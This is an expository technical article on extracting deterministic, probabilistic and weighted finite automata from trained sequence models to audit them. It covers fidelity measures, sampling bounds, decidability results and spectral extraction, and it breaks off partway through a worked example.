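# Extracting weighted automata from trained sequence models as an auditing method

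## Sequence models, finite automata and the idea of auditing a substitute

Automaton extraction methods take a trained neural network that processes strings and build a finite automaton that approximates its behavior. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads symbols. It can be small enough to inspect, so people can study it in place of the network. A simpler model used this way is called a surrogate. Researchers began extracting automata around 1990, mostly to see what rules a network had learned. Some now also aim to audit a network for safety by checking the automaton instead.

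Auditors use a substitute because the original model has too many possible input strings to test one by one. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that an auditor who can only feed in strings and look at the outputs must, in the worst case, try every string that a safety claim covers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of length ten. An automaton also handles more strings than anyone could list, but it has finitely many states, so an algorithm can often answer a question about all the strings by checking the states.

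### Sequence models as functions on strings

Fix a finite alphabet Σ and write Σ* for the set of all finite strings over it. For a language model the symbols are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the outside, a trained sequence model is a function on Σ*. A classifier gives each string a label, such as accept or reject. A language model gives each string a probability distribution over the next token, and one of the options is a special symbol for stopping. Multiplying these probabilities along a string w = w₁w₂…wₙ, and then by the probability of stopping, gives the probability of the whole string:

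P(w) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) ⋯ P(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁) · P(stop | w)

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a string one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. It starts from a fixed vector h₀ and applies the same learned function at every step, hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, wₜ). A second function turns the latest vector into the output. That vector holds everything the network retains about the string so far, so the network resembles an automaton. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, describe an RNN classifier as a deterministic state machine, though possibly an infinite one. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (2023) notes that the machine is finite on a real computer, which stores each number at finite precision. But a hidden state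 of 100 numbers at 16 bits each can take up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ values, too many for an auditor to examine, so extraction is useful only if a far smaller machine behaves in nearly the same way.

A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, looks back at all the earlier tokens instead of carrying one vector forward. In the one-layer version that Agarwal and colleagues define, every token i has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, and the current token n also has a query vector qₙ. The layer computes a weighted average of the values, in which tokens whose keys match the query count for more:

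hₙ = Σᵢ vᵢ exp(qₙ·kᵢ) / Σᵢ exp(qₙ·kᵢ), with both sums running over i = 1, …, n

A transformer's attention layer has more to draw on as the string gets longer. This helps with long-range dependencies but makes it less clear what the states of a matching automaton would be. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) presents an extraction method that works on any language model, but remarks that the analogy with automata does not hold for transformers.

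### Three kinds of automaton

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of an alphabet Σ, a finite set of states Q, a start state q₀, a set F of accepting states and a transition function δ that gives the next state for each state and symbol. It accepts a string if reading the string from q₀ ends in a state in F. For example, a DFA with four states can recognize the strings of 0s and 1s that do not contain 000. The machine is in one of the first three states if the string so far does not contain 000 and ends in zero, one or two 0s, respectively, and in the fourth if it contains 000. From each of the first three states, which are accepting, a 0 moves the machine to the next state and a 1 returns it to the first. The fourth state leads only to itself. The machine accepts 10010 and rejects 100010.

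In a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA), each state carries a probability distribution over the next symbol and stopping. Write W(q, σ) for the probability that state q gives to σ, and qᵢ for the state after i symbols. Then

P(w) = W(q₀, w₁) · W(q₁, w₂) ⋯ W(qₙ₋₁, wₙ) · W(qₙ, stop)

For example, let state 1 produce a with probability 0.5 and stay in state 1, produce b with probability 0.3 and move to state 2, or stop with probability 0.2. Let state 2 produce a with probability 0.6 and return to state 1, or stop with probability 0.4. The string ab has probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06. State 2 never produces b, so no string containing bb can occur.

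A weighted finite automaton (WFA) gives each string a real number, which need not be a probability. Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, write it with a start vector α, one square matrix M(σ) for each symbol and an end vector β:

f(w) = αᵀ M(w₁) M(w₂) ⋯ M(wₙ) β

A WFA with r states thus stores r numbers and updates them linearly with each symbol it reads. It can also be drawn as a graph in which several paths may spell the same string. The string's value is then found by multiplying the weights along each of those paths and adding the products.

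Denis and Esposito, in *Rational stochastic languages*, give an example with a single letter a that is equivalent to tossing a fair coin to choose between a process that stops with probability 1/2 at every step and one that stops with probability 3/4. As a WFA, this has α = (1/2, 1/2), β = (1/2, 3/4) and a diagonal matrix M(a) with entries 1/2 and 1/4. The string a has probability 1/8 + 3/32 = 7/32.

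Every PDFA is a WFA. Its start vector has a 1 for the start state and 0 elsewhere, its matrices hold the transition probabilities, and its end vector holds the stopping probabilities. But not every WFA can be written as a PDFA, as the coin example shows. As the run of a's gets longer, it becomes more likely that the string came from the slower process, so the probability of stopping falls from 5/8 to 7/12 to 11/20 and on towards 1/2 without ever repeating. A PDFA cannot reproduce this sequence because it has only finitely many stopping probabilities.

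A hidden Markov model moves at random among hidden states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. An observer sees only the symbols. These models can define the same distributions as weighted finite automata (WFAs) with non-negative weights. Denis and Esposito prove that WFAs with negative weights can define some distributions that no WFA with non-negative weights can.

### The audit in four steps

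An audit through a surrogate goes as follows.

1. Extract an automaton from the network.
2. Measure its fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the network's on a stated set or distribution of strings.
3. Check a safety property on the automaton, for instance that it never produces a forbidden sequence.
4. Carry the verdict back to the network, with an allowance for whatever disagreement remains.

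Suppose the two-state PDFA above was extracted from a language model and the forbidden sequence is bb. Every b leads to state 2, and state 2 cannot produce a b, so the automaton never generates bb in a string of any length. This guarantee does not carry over to the network, because language models normally give every token some positive probability. A sequence that is impossible in the automaton can then at best be rare in the network, and how rare depends on the automaton's fidelity.

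Agarwal and colleagues propose a formal version of the second step, a statistical test that draws samples from a model and accepts if the model's distribution lies within a chosen tolerance of a given WFA. They call an acceptance a "certificate of abstraction", meant to justify using the automaton to reason about the model. The number of samples grows exponentially with the length of the strings the test must cover, and they have not run the method on a real transformer.

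One way the audit can fail is through a fidelity gap between the surrogate and the network. The surrogate may agree with the network on almost every string in a sample but differ on the few that the safety property is about. An auditor cannot always rule out such differences with an exact comparison. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud note in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning* that whether a WFA and an RNN agree on every string is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in all cases.

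Checking the extracted automaton can also be difficult. Most questions about DFAs are routine to answer, but some simple questions about WFAs are undecidable. Denis and Esposito show that no algorithm can decide, for every WFA with rational weights, whether it defines a probability distribution. The difficulty is in checking that no string receives a negative value. An auditor with a WFA that copies the network exactly may therefore still be unable to answer such a question about it. Allowing only non-negative weights avoids this particular problem. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (2025) does this, though the restriction limits what the automata can express.

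### Rule extraction in the 1990s and Kolen's objection

The early work came out of grammatical inference, the problem of recovering a grammar from example strings. C. Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and colleagues trained small RNNs to recognise regular languages, which are the sets of strings that DFAs can recognise. They favoured second-order networks, in which each weight multiplies the product of a state neuron S and an input neuron I:

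Sᵢ(t+1) = g( Σⱼₖ Wᵢⱼₖ Sⱼ(t) Iₖ(t) )

Here g is a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. (With a linear function in its place, the network is equivalent to a WFA.)

The state vectors of a well-trained network tended to gather in clusters, and the researchers supposed that each cluster corresponded to a state of some DFA. The procedure in Omlin and Giles (1996), *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, cuts the range of each of the N state neurons into q equal intervals, which divides the space of vectors into q^N cells. It starts from the initial vector and tries each symbol in turn. Whenever the network enters a new cell, the procedure adds a state to the DFA and uses the first vector in that cell to represent the whole cell. When no new cells appear, a standard algorithm merges redundant states. Different values of q can yield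 different DFAs, and Omlin and Giles recommend the smallest one that classifies the training strings correctly.

In the early 1990s, Giles, Miller and colleagues (*Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*) extracted DFAs from networks trained on a randomly generated ten-state grammar that they had not looked at. Three of their four networks learned the 1,000 training strings. The DFA they picked matched the grammar exactly, but the networks still misclassified some of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually under 1%.

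Omlin and Giles trained 25 networks on 1,000 strings from a random ten-state DFA and tested them on random strings of length 100. The networks misclassified 4.61% of these strings on average, and the smallest consistent DFAs extracted from them misclassified 0.02%. The DFAs and the networks must therefore have disagreed on at least about 4.6% of the strings. This is a good result for someone who wants the grammar, but an auditor who checked those DFAs would have been examining a better classifier than the one in use. High accuracy on the task doesn't show that an extracted automaton is faithful to the network.

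Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1994) objected to treating clusters as states. In automata theory, two states are the same if and only if they lead to the same outputs for all future inputs. Clustering instead treats two vectors as the same state because they lie close together. Kolen built a network with three state units in which nearby points soon diverge. A thousand starting points within a ball of radius 0.01 lay on both sides of the boundary between two outputs by the seventh step, and had spread across the network's whole range of behaviour by the fiftieth. However finely the space of such a network is divided, each cell eventually splits into several paths, so a deterministic system looks random.

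Kolen's other argument concerns the observer. In its example, a point moves around a circle while an observer records at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. Over many rotation speeds, the records form a language that needs a context-free grammar, which is beyond any finite automaton. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language becomes context-sensitive, a harder class still, even though the point's motion has not changed. Kolen concludes that the researcher's bias makes a continuous system equivalent to a finite automaton. The network's real dynamics may not matter if it is only a means of designing an automaton and is discarded afterwards. This exemption does not cover an audit, because people go on using the network.

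Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, responded to Kolen with experiments on the Tomita grammars, seven small languages of 0s and 1s that have become a standard test. They trained second-order networks from random initial hidden states, clustered the state vectors and found that the extracted DFAs depended very little on the initial states. This is good evidence that extraction is stable on small regular languages, but it only partly answers Kolen. Their method keeps only the most frequent transition from each cluster, so the extracted automaton cannot show the splitting that Kolen predicted. All seven languages also have a small DFA to find, which nobody can assume of a network trained on other data.

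### The revival and the question of access

Work picked up again from 2018, with larger networks and different methods. Omlin and Giles had demonstrated their technique on networks with eight state neurons, but dividing the state space into a grid of cells is impractical for the hundreds or thousands of hidden values in a modern RNN. In 2018, Weiss and colleagues instead used L*, an algorithm that learns a DFA by querying whether individual strings are accepted and whether its proposed DFAs are correct. The extraction found short strings that some of their networks misclassified, even though those networks had scored 100% on both training and test data. In the same year, Ayache and colleagues extracted WFAs from language-model RNNs to capture the numbers a model assigns to strings rather than just labels. They used the Hankel matrix, a table of the model's values on prefixes joined to suffixes.

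White-box extraction methods, including all the clustering methods, read the network's hidden states, while black-box methods, such as that of Ayache and colleagues, use only its outputs. The 2018 method of Weiss and colleagues gets its labels from the outputs, but it is white-box because it partitions the hidden states to look for errors in a proposed DFA. In a tutorial in *Formal Abstractions of Neural Sequence Models*, Weiss (2021) compares that search with the black-box alternative of testing random strings. The search is faster, but it is more complicated and requires an RNN whose hidden states are accessible, whereas random testing works on any network.

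An auditor may have to use black-box extraction, since the developer of a proprietary model can keep its internals private. This method also weakens Kolen's objection, because it ignores where the hidden vectors lie and groups prefixes by the outputs that follow them, which is close to the definition of a state that Kolen insisted on. But it can compare only finitely many continuations, so the model may still give different outputs for two prefixes that the automaton treats as one state when they are followed by a continuation that nobody tried.

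## How fidelity is measured and what a test sample can certify

Researchers cannot compare a network with an automaton on every continuation, so they compare them on a sample of strings and report a score. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, contrasts this empirical fidelity with stricter methods that force a surrogate to give the same output as the original model on every input in a stated domain. Work on extracting automata from neural networks has mostly had to rely on empirical scores, which depend on which strings the tester tries and what the tester counts as a disagreement.

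Below, P is the network's distribution over strings, Q is the automaton's, and D is the distribution from which the tester draws strings.

### Measures of disagreement

For classifiers the usual measure is label agreement, the probability that both machines give a string the same label:

agreement = Pr( network(w) = automaton(w) ), with w drawn from D

An automaton can score well on fidelity without capturing anything about the network. Suppose the network accepts exactly the binary strings that don't contain 000. Only about 0.03% of binary strings of length 100 avoid 000, so an automaton that rejects everything agrees with the network on about 99.97% of them.

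For language models, researchers compare predictions of the next symbol. The word error rate (WER) is the share of test prefixes u after which the two models have different top symbols:

WER = (number of prefixes u where top symbol of P ≠ top symbol of Q) / (number of prefixes)

In language processing, word error rate (WER) normally compares a model's top prediction with the symbol that actually comes next in the data. *Distillation of weighted automata from recurrent neural networks using a spectral approach* (Eyraud and Ayache, 2021) instead compares the automaton's top prediction with the network's, so its WER measures fidelity rather than accuracy. WER considers only the top symbol. If the network gives a forbidden token a probability of 1%, the WER is usually the same whether the automaton gives that token 1% or 0.

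Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) covers the k most likely next symbols. Let a₁, …, aₖ be the automaton's ranking after prefix u and b₁, …, bₖ the network's. Then

NDCGₖ(u) = [ Σᵢ P(aᵢ | u) / log₂(i+1) ] / [ Σᵢ P(bᵢ | u) / log₂(i+1) ]

and the tester averages over prefixes. A perfect score is 1. The formula uses the network's probabilities but only the order of the automaton's, so an automaton with badly wrong probabilities can score 1 if it ranks the symbols correctly. It is also lenient about near-ties. On one of the 48 artificial problems from PAutomaC, a competition in learning probabilistic automata, Eyraud and Ayache reached an NDCG of 1.0 to three decimals, while their lowest WER was 0.243. Swapping two almost equally likely symbols costs little in NDCG, but WER counts it as a full error if one of them was the top symbol.

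Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ ln Q(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁) ), summed over the N tokens of the test set

Perplexity on held-out data measures how well the automaton predicts the data, so an automaton and a network can have equal perplexity and make their mistakes in different places. Weiss and colleagues left perplexity out of their 2019 comparison of extraction methods because spectral extraction can return a WFA whose values are not probabilities, and perplexity uses logarithms, which are undefined for negative values.

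The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models directly:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) ln( P(w) / Q(w) ), summed over all strings w

With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. On the network's own samples, the automaton's perplexity divided by the network's is approximately the exponential of the KL divergence per token. In *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata*, Suresh, Roark and colleagues (2021) choose an automaton's weights to minimise this divergence, and point out that it is finite only if Q gives a positive probability to every string that P can produce. This is a problem for an auditor. The two-state PDFA in the previous section never produces bb, so the divergence is infinite for any network that gives bb even a tiny probability, however good the match is elsewhere. The reverse divergence KL(Q‖P) can be finite, but it averages over the automaton's strings,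 none of which contains bb.

Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to the same event, as Chen and Kiefer (2014), in *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains*, define it:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(E) − Q(E)| over events E = ½ Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|

An event is any set of strings, such as all strings containing a forbidden sequence, so this is the natural measure for applying a conclusion about the automaton to the network. However, it limits only the absolute difference in probability. At a distance of 0.01, an event with probability zero in the automaton can have a probability of 1% in the network, which may be far too high.

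The largest pointwise error, max |P(w) − Q(w)|, measures the biggest difference on any single string, so it can be tiny even when the two models give probability to entirely different strings. If P is uniform over a million strings and Q is uniform over a million others, the largest pointwise error is 0.000001, but the total variation distance is 1.

Weiss and colleagues use the name "total variation distance" for the largest pointwise gap between next-token distributions, so the two are easy to confuse. Their extraction method treats two distributions as equal if no symbol's probability differs by more than a tolerance, usually 0.1. With 20 symbols, this rule would treat a distribution that gives ten symbols 0.1 each as equal to one that gives 0.1 to each of the other ten. On a benchmark language with 20 symbols, the method accepted a single-state automaton, which makes the same prediction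 whatever came before. Its top symbol differed from the network's in 37.6% of predictions (the WER), though its NDCG was 0.891. With a tolerance of 0.05 and some other settings loosened, the method produced a 152-state automaton with a WER of 9.3%.

### The choice of test strings

Label agreement, WER, NDCG and perplexity all depend on D. The KL divergence always uses P as its distribution. Total variation and pointwise error compare what the models themselves generate, so a string that neither model is likely to generate has almost no effect on either measure, even if a user could easily type it.

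Testers mostly choose between three sources of strings. Training data, or held-out data from the same source, resembles the inputs the network was built for, but an outside auditor may not have it, and the network was trained most on strings like these. Uniform random sampling needs no data and gives every string of a given length the same chance of being chosen. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, though, nearly all of these strings are gibberish, and the example of 000 shows that nearly all of them can also belong to the same class. Sampling from the network itself requires only the ability to run it, and covers the strings it is likely to produce.

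Eyraud and Ayache prefer to judge an extraction on the network's own samples. For each problem, they used 1,000 of these samples and 1,000 strings from the task's test set. The average WER on the PAutomaC problems was 0.259 on the network's samples and 0.254 on the test set. The two should be close when the network has learned its task well. The choice of strings used to build the automaton had a larger effect. When these were uniformly random instead of sampled from the network, the WER on the network's samples rose to 0.336.

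None of these sources resembles the inputs of someone trying to make a model misbehave. If a new distribution D′ gives no string more than C times its probability under D, the disagreement rate under D′ is at most C times the rate under D. A rate of 0.1% under D can rise to at most 1% for users whose strings are each up to ten times as likely. But for an attacker who always sends one chosen string, C is so large that the bound is useless.

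### What a clean test establishes

Suppose the network and the automaton disagree on a fraction ε of strings under D. The probability that n independent strings show no disagreement is

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn)

and the right-hand side is at most δ whenever ε is at least ln(1/δ)/n. A tester who sees n agreements and no disagreement can therefore conclude, with confidence 1 − δ, that

ε < ln(1/δ) / n

For 95% confidence ln(1/δ) = ln 20, or about 3, so 3,000 agreements put the disagreement rate below about 0.001.

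This bound is attractive because it doesn't depend on the size of the network or the vocabulary, but ruling out rare disagreements takes a large sample. Certifying a disagreement rate of at most one in a million takes about three million strings. At a certified rate of 0.001, a service that handles a million strings a day could differ from its automaton on a thousand of them, and the bound doesn't restrict which ones.

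If the test shows some disagreements, Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar bound. The true disagreement rate is at most the observed rate plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For 3,000 strings at 95% confidence, the extra term is about 0.022.

Both bounds assume independent strings. The prefixes of one string are not independent, so a test that makes 50 predictions on each of 2,000 strings has 2,000 independent observations, not 100,000. The bounds also assume that the tester chose the automaton before drawing the test strings. If the tester tries K automata on the same sample and keeps one that never disagreed with the model, the bound becomes ln(K/δ)/n, which for 25 candidates and 3,000 strings is 0.002 instead of 0.001. This kind of selection is common in published results. For example, Eyraud and Ayache report the best score across many settings. Reporting the best score is reasonable for showing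 what a method can do, but a certificate would need a fresh sample.

Weiss and colleagues use sampling during extraction to decide when to stop. In their experiments, they accept an automaton if they check up to 500 sampled strings and find no prefix at which it differs from the network by more than the tolerance. They describe the result as only a "probable guarantee". If 500 strings drawn from a fixed distribution contain no such prefix, the formula above puts the share of strings that do contain one below 0.6%.

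### How small errors add up over a string

Tests of language models often report an average per token, which can look much better than the match on whole strings. Suresh and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between whole strings is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the prefixes that the network produces:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ E[ KL( P(· | w₁…wᵢ₋₁) ‖ Q(· | w₁…wᵢ₋₁) ) ]

KL divergence adds up over tokens, so an automaton that is off by an average of 0.01 nats per token is off by 1 nat over 100 tokens. By Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), the total variation distance is then at most √0.5, or about 0.71. At 200 tokens the bound is 1, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

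The real distance can come fairly close to the upper limit given by Pinsker's inequality. Suppose the network produces 100 tokens, each a or b with probability 0.5, and the automaton assigns probability 0.57 to a at every step. The divergence is about 0.0099 nats per token. The probability of at most 53 a's is 0.76 under the network and 0.24 under the automaton, so the total variation distance is about 0.52. An audit of a property that depends on such a count could easily reach the wrong verdict, even if the automaton appears to match the network closely on each token.

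The same arithmetic applies to top-symbol agreement. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses replacement models, in which more interpretable components stand in for parts of a transformer, and reports that the smallest one matched the original's top token 98.7% of the time. If mismatches were independent, the two would agree on every token of a 100-token continuation only 27% of the time. The test used 50 prompts for each stage of the task and each model size. Even a perfect score on 50 prompts would show only that the disagreement rate is below 6%, at 95% confidence. The study also reports KL divergence, but only over the 100 highest logits, so the measure leaves out all other tokens.

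### Distances that an algorithm can compute

Sampling would be unnecessary if an algorithm could work out the distance from the descriptions of the two models. For two automata this is sometimes possible. The square of the L2 distance expands into three sums:

Σ (P(w) − Q(w))² = Σ P(w)² − 2 Σ P(w)Q(w) + Σ Q(w)²

The squared L2 distance between two automata expands into sums of products of their values, each over infinitely many strings. These sums can be computed exactly, because the product of two automata's values is the value of a larger automaton whose states are pairs of their states, and the total weight of all paths through a finite automaton can be found exactly. Cortes, Mohri and Rastogi use this in *On the Computation of Some Standard Distances between Probabilistic Automata* to compute the L2 distance in polynomial time. The same method works for the Lp distance, which sums the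 pth powers of the differences, for every even p.

With odd p, the absolute value prevents the expansion, and Cortes and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. Lyngsø and Pedersen (2001), in *Complexity of Comparing Hidden Markov Models*, had already shown NP-hardness for L1 (twice the total variation distance), for the largest pointwise error, and for finding the string a hidden Markov model is most likely to generate. Kiefer, in *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models*, proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether the total variation distance exceeds a given threshold. Approximating the distance is possible but #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

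The L2 distance is easy to compute, but it is a poor guide to the total variation distance, which an auditor would want. For two uniform distributions over separate sets of a million strings each, the L2 distance is only 0.0014, although the total variation distance is 1.

Some comparisons are easier. Cortes and colleagues give an algorithm that tests whether two probabilistic automata are exactly equivalent, in time cubic in their combined size. The KL divergence between them can also be computed efficiently if each automaton has at most one path per string, as every PDFA does. Determinism also makes equivalence easier to check for automata that only accept or reject strings. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that the check takes polynomial time for DFAs but is PSPACE-complete for non-deterministic automata.

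Comparing an automaton with a network is harder. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, study RNN language models that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their proof that equivalence is undecidable starts from a one-state automaton that produces the symbol *a* or stops, each with probability 1/2. They then build a network that simulates a Turing machine in its hidden state, one step per symbol. The network's outputs match the automaton's until the machine halts, so the two are equivalent exactly if the machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. A distance is zero only between equivalent models, so no algorithm can compute a distance for all such pairs either.

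The simulation needs numbers of unlimited precision, which real networks do not have, but restricted versions of the problem are still hard. Equivalence is EXP-hard even when only strings up to a given length are compared, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists. If the network defines a proper probability distribution, an algorithm can decide whether the largest pointwise error exceeds a threshold c by listing strings until the unlisted ones have total probability at most c under each model. This problem is NP-hard when string length is bounded, and Marzouk and de la Higuera argue that it remains NP-hard for networks that store each number in two bits.

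That hardness result has limited relevance to networks, because the network in the proof ignores its input history. The difficulty comes from a non-deterministic automaton that encodes a logical formula, so the proof does not cover PDFAs, which are deterministic. The proof also needs a threshold c that shrinks exponentially with string length. For a fixed threshold such as 0.001, a search can drop every prefix to which both models give less than 0.001, which leaves at most 1,000 prefixes per model at each length. This check takes little compute, but almost every long string passes automatically because both models give it a probability far below 0.001.

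### Fidelity outside the test distribution

Exact comparison is mostly infeasible, so an auditor has to rely on samples and hope that agreement on them extends to other inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether it does in small transformers. They trained two-layer models on balanced bracket sequences with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten deep. Then they simplified the second attention layer, either by projecting its keys and queries onto a few main directions or by replacing each key and query with the nearest cluster centre. The clustering resembles what Omlin, Giles and others did to RNN states.

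On bracket structures that had occurred in training, a simplified model with only four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably. A second simplified model, which put all attention on the single highest-scoring token, matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting. There the original was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified model did slightly better. An auditor would worry more about this second mismatch, because the simplified model succeeds on inputs where the original fails.

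Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplifying one attention head that seems to copy earlier words cut agreement with the original model on repeated words to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues to the right bracket. The models were small and were simplified one component at a time, and none of the surrogates was an automaton. However, an automaton built from a sample of strings could fail in the same way.

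Later work has found the same pattern in other settings and suggested a cause. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained a small network on an easy and a hard feature, then kept only the two strongest directions of its internal representation. The network identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four directions to identify the hard one better than chance. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts house prices, using only data from the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's fidelity held up for the richest tenth but fell to 0.289 for the poorest, where the network's behaviour was highly non-linear.

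*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) examined circuits, small subsets of a language model's connections meant to account for its behaviour on a task. For seven pairs of task variants, the circuit found on either variant was markedly less faithful on the other. In four of these pairs, the task was to work out which person a sentence refers to, and in three of those four, the variants differed only in that one used names and the other used letters. Arithmetic and sequence completion had no such pairs.

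Two models can also give matching outputs for different reasons. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, asked how well one large language model can stand in for another. They gave eleven models 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions, then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much each answer shifted. For the median pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.72 between their answers but 0.45 between the effects of the deletions. Part of the higher figure reflects both models answering correctly. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the correlation between answers fell from 0.66 across all questions to 0.42 on those whose correct answer was true and 0.35 on those whose correct answer was false. An auditor can apply the same test to an extracted automaton by editing the sampled strings and checking whether its outputs change in the same way as the original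 model's.

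## Spectral extraction from a table of prefixes and suffixes

Spectral extraction builds a WFA from a network's outputs alone. The extractor queries the network on chosen strings, arranges the values in a table and factorises the table with standard linear algebra. Researchers first used the method to learn automata from data, estimating the table's entries by counting strings in a sample. Querying a trained network gives the exact values, so the extractor doesn't need to estimate them.

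### The Hankel matrix and its rank

Let f(w) be the value that a network gives to the string w, such as its probability. The Hankel matrix H of f has a row for every prefix p and a column for every suffix s, with the entry

H(p, s) = f(ps)

Both p and s range over all strings, including the empty string ε, so the matrix is infinite. Its entries also repeat; for example, the value of ab appears in row ab and column ε, in row a and column b, and in row ε and column ab.

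The rank of H is the number of linearly independent rows. Carlyle and Paz (1971) and Fliess (1974) proved that some WFA computes f if and only if this rank is finite, and that the number of states in the smallest such WFA equals the rank.

It is easy to see why a WFA with d states cannot have a Hankel matrix of rank higher than d. Write M(p) for the product of the matrices for the symbols of p. Then

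H(p, s) = [αᵀ M(p)] · [M(s) β]

The d numbers in the first bracket depend only on the prefix, and the d numbers in the second depend only on the suffix, so H is the product of a matrix with d columns and a matrix with d rows. Conversely, if H has rank d, we can choose d independent rows, and every other row is a weighted sum of these. This includes the rows for the chosen prefixes with a symbol σ added at the end, and the weights for those rows are the entries of M(σ).

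The smallest DFA for a language has one state for each distinct row of the table of labels. A WFA needs only as many states as the table has linearly independent rows, so it can be smaller. Some functions have no WFA. For example, if f is 1 on strings of n a's followed by n b's and 0 on everything else, the rows for a, aa, aaa and so on are all linearly independent, so the rank is infinite.

Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2018), in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, identify a class of networks whose Hankel matrices always have finite rank. They take the second-order RNNs that Giles and Omlin used and remove the sigmoid, which makes the update linear. Each input symbol is a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere, which selects one matrix from the network's weights. The network processes a symbol by multiplying its hidden state by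 that matrix, as a WFA does. They prove that linear networks with n hidden units compute exactly the same functions as WFAs with n states. An auditor could read the automaton for such a network directly from its weights. Networks in practical use are non-linear, and their Hankel matrices may have infinite rank, so a WFA can usually only approximate them.

### The algorithm

An extractor works with a finite block of the Hankel matrix. The version that Ayache and colleagues use has four steps.

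1. Choose a set of prefixes and a set of suffixes. They sample strings, then add all the prefixes of each string to one set and all its suffixes to the other.
2. Query the network for f(uv) for every chosen prefix u and suffix v. These values fill the table H. For each symbol σ, also query f(uσv), which fills a shifted table H_σ.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition H = U D Vᵀ. The columns of U and of V are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and D is a diagonal matrix of singular values in decreasing order. Keep the r largest singular values and the matching columns of U and V.
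4. Read off a WFA with r states:

αᵀ = hᵀ V,  β = D⁻¹ Uᵀ h′,  M(σ) = D⁻¹ Uᵀ H_σ V

The vector h is the row of H for the empty prefix, and h′ is the column for the empty suffix. If the block has the same rank d as the infinite matrix and r = d, the WFA computes f exactly. Otherwise, keeping only the r largest singular values gives the rank-r matrix closest to the block, and the WFA approximates f.

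The auditor chooses r and can trade fidelity for a smaller automaton. The number of queries depends mainly on the size of the alphabet. With 1,000 prefixes and 1,000 suffixes, the tables have 21 million cells for an alphabet of 20 symbols and about 50 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, though some cells contain the same string. Agarwal and colleagues apply the method to a one-layer transformer after rewriting it as an RNN. They use every string up to a fixed length as both prefix and suffix, so the tables grow exponentially with that length.

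### A worked example

The coin-tossing process described earlier, which picks one of two stopping probabilities at the start, gives a string of n a's the probability

f(aⁿ) = ¼(½)ⁿ + ⅜(¼)ⁿ

With ε and a as both the prefixes and the suffixes, the two tables are

H = [[0.625, 0.21875], [0.21875, 0.0859]]

H_a = [[0.21875, 0.0859], [0.0859, 0.0371]]

The singular values of H are about 0.7026 and 0.0083. If the extractor keeps both, the matrix M(a) has eigenvalues ½ and ¼, the two decay rates in the formula. The values of four strings, from ε to aaa, are then enough to determine the probability of every string.

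The states do not have to correspond to the two coins, however. A change of coordinates alters the weights of a WFA but not the values it computes, and in one choice of coordinates the extracted automaton is

α = (0.625, 0.21875),  β = (1, 0),  M(a) = [[0, −⅛], [1, ¾]]

This WFA gives every string its correct probability, but one of its weights is negative, so the weights cannot all be probabilities of moving between states.

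The second singular value is only about 1% of the first, which makes it tempting to drop. The one-state automaton that results computes approximately

g(aⁿ) = 0.624 · 0.3595ⁿ

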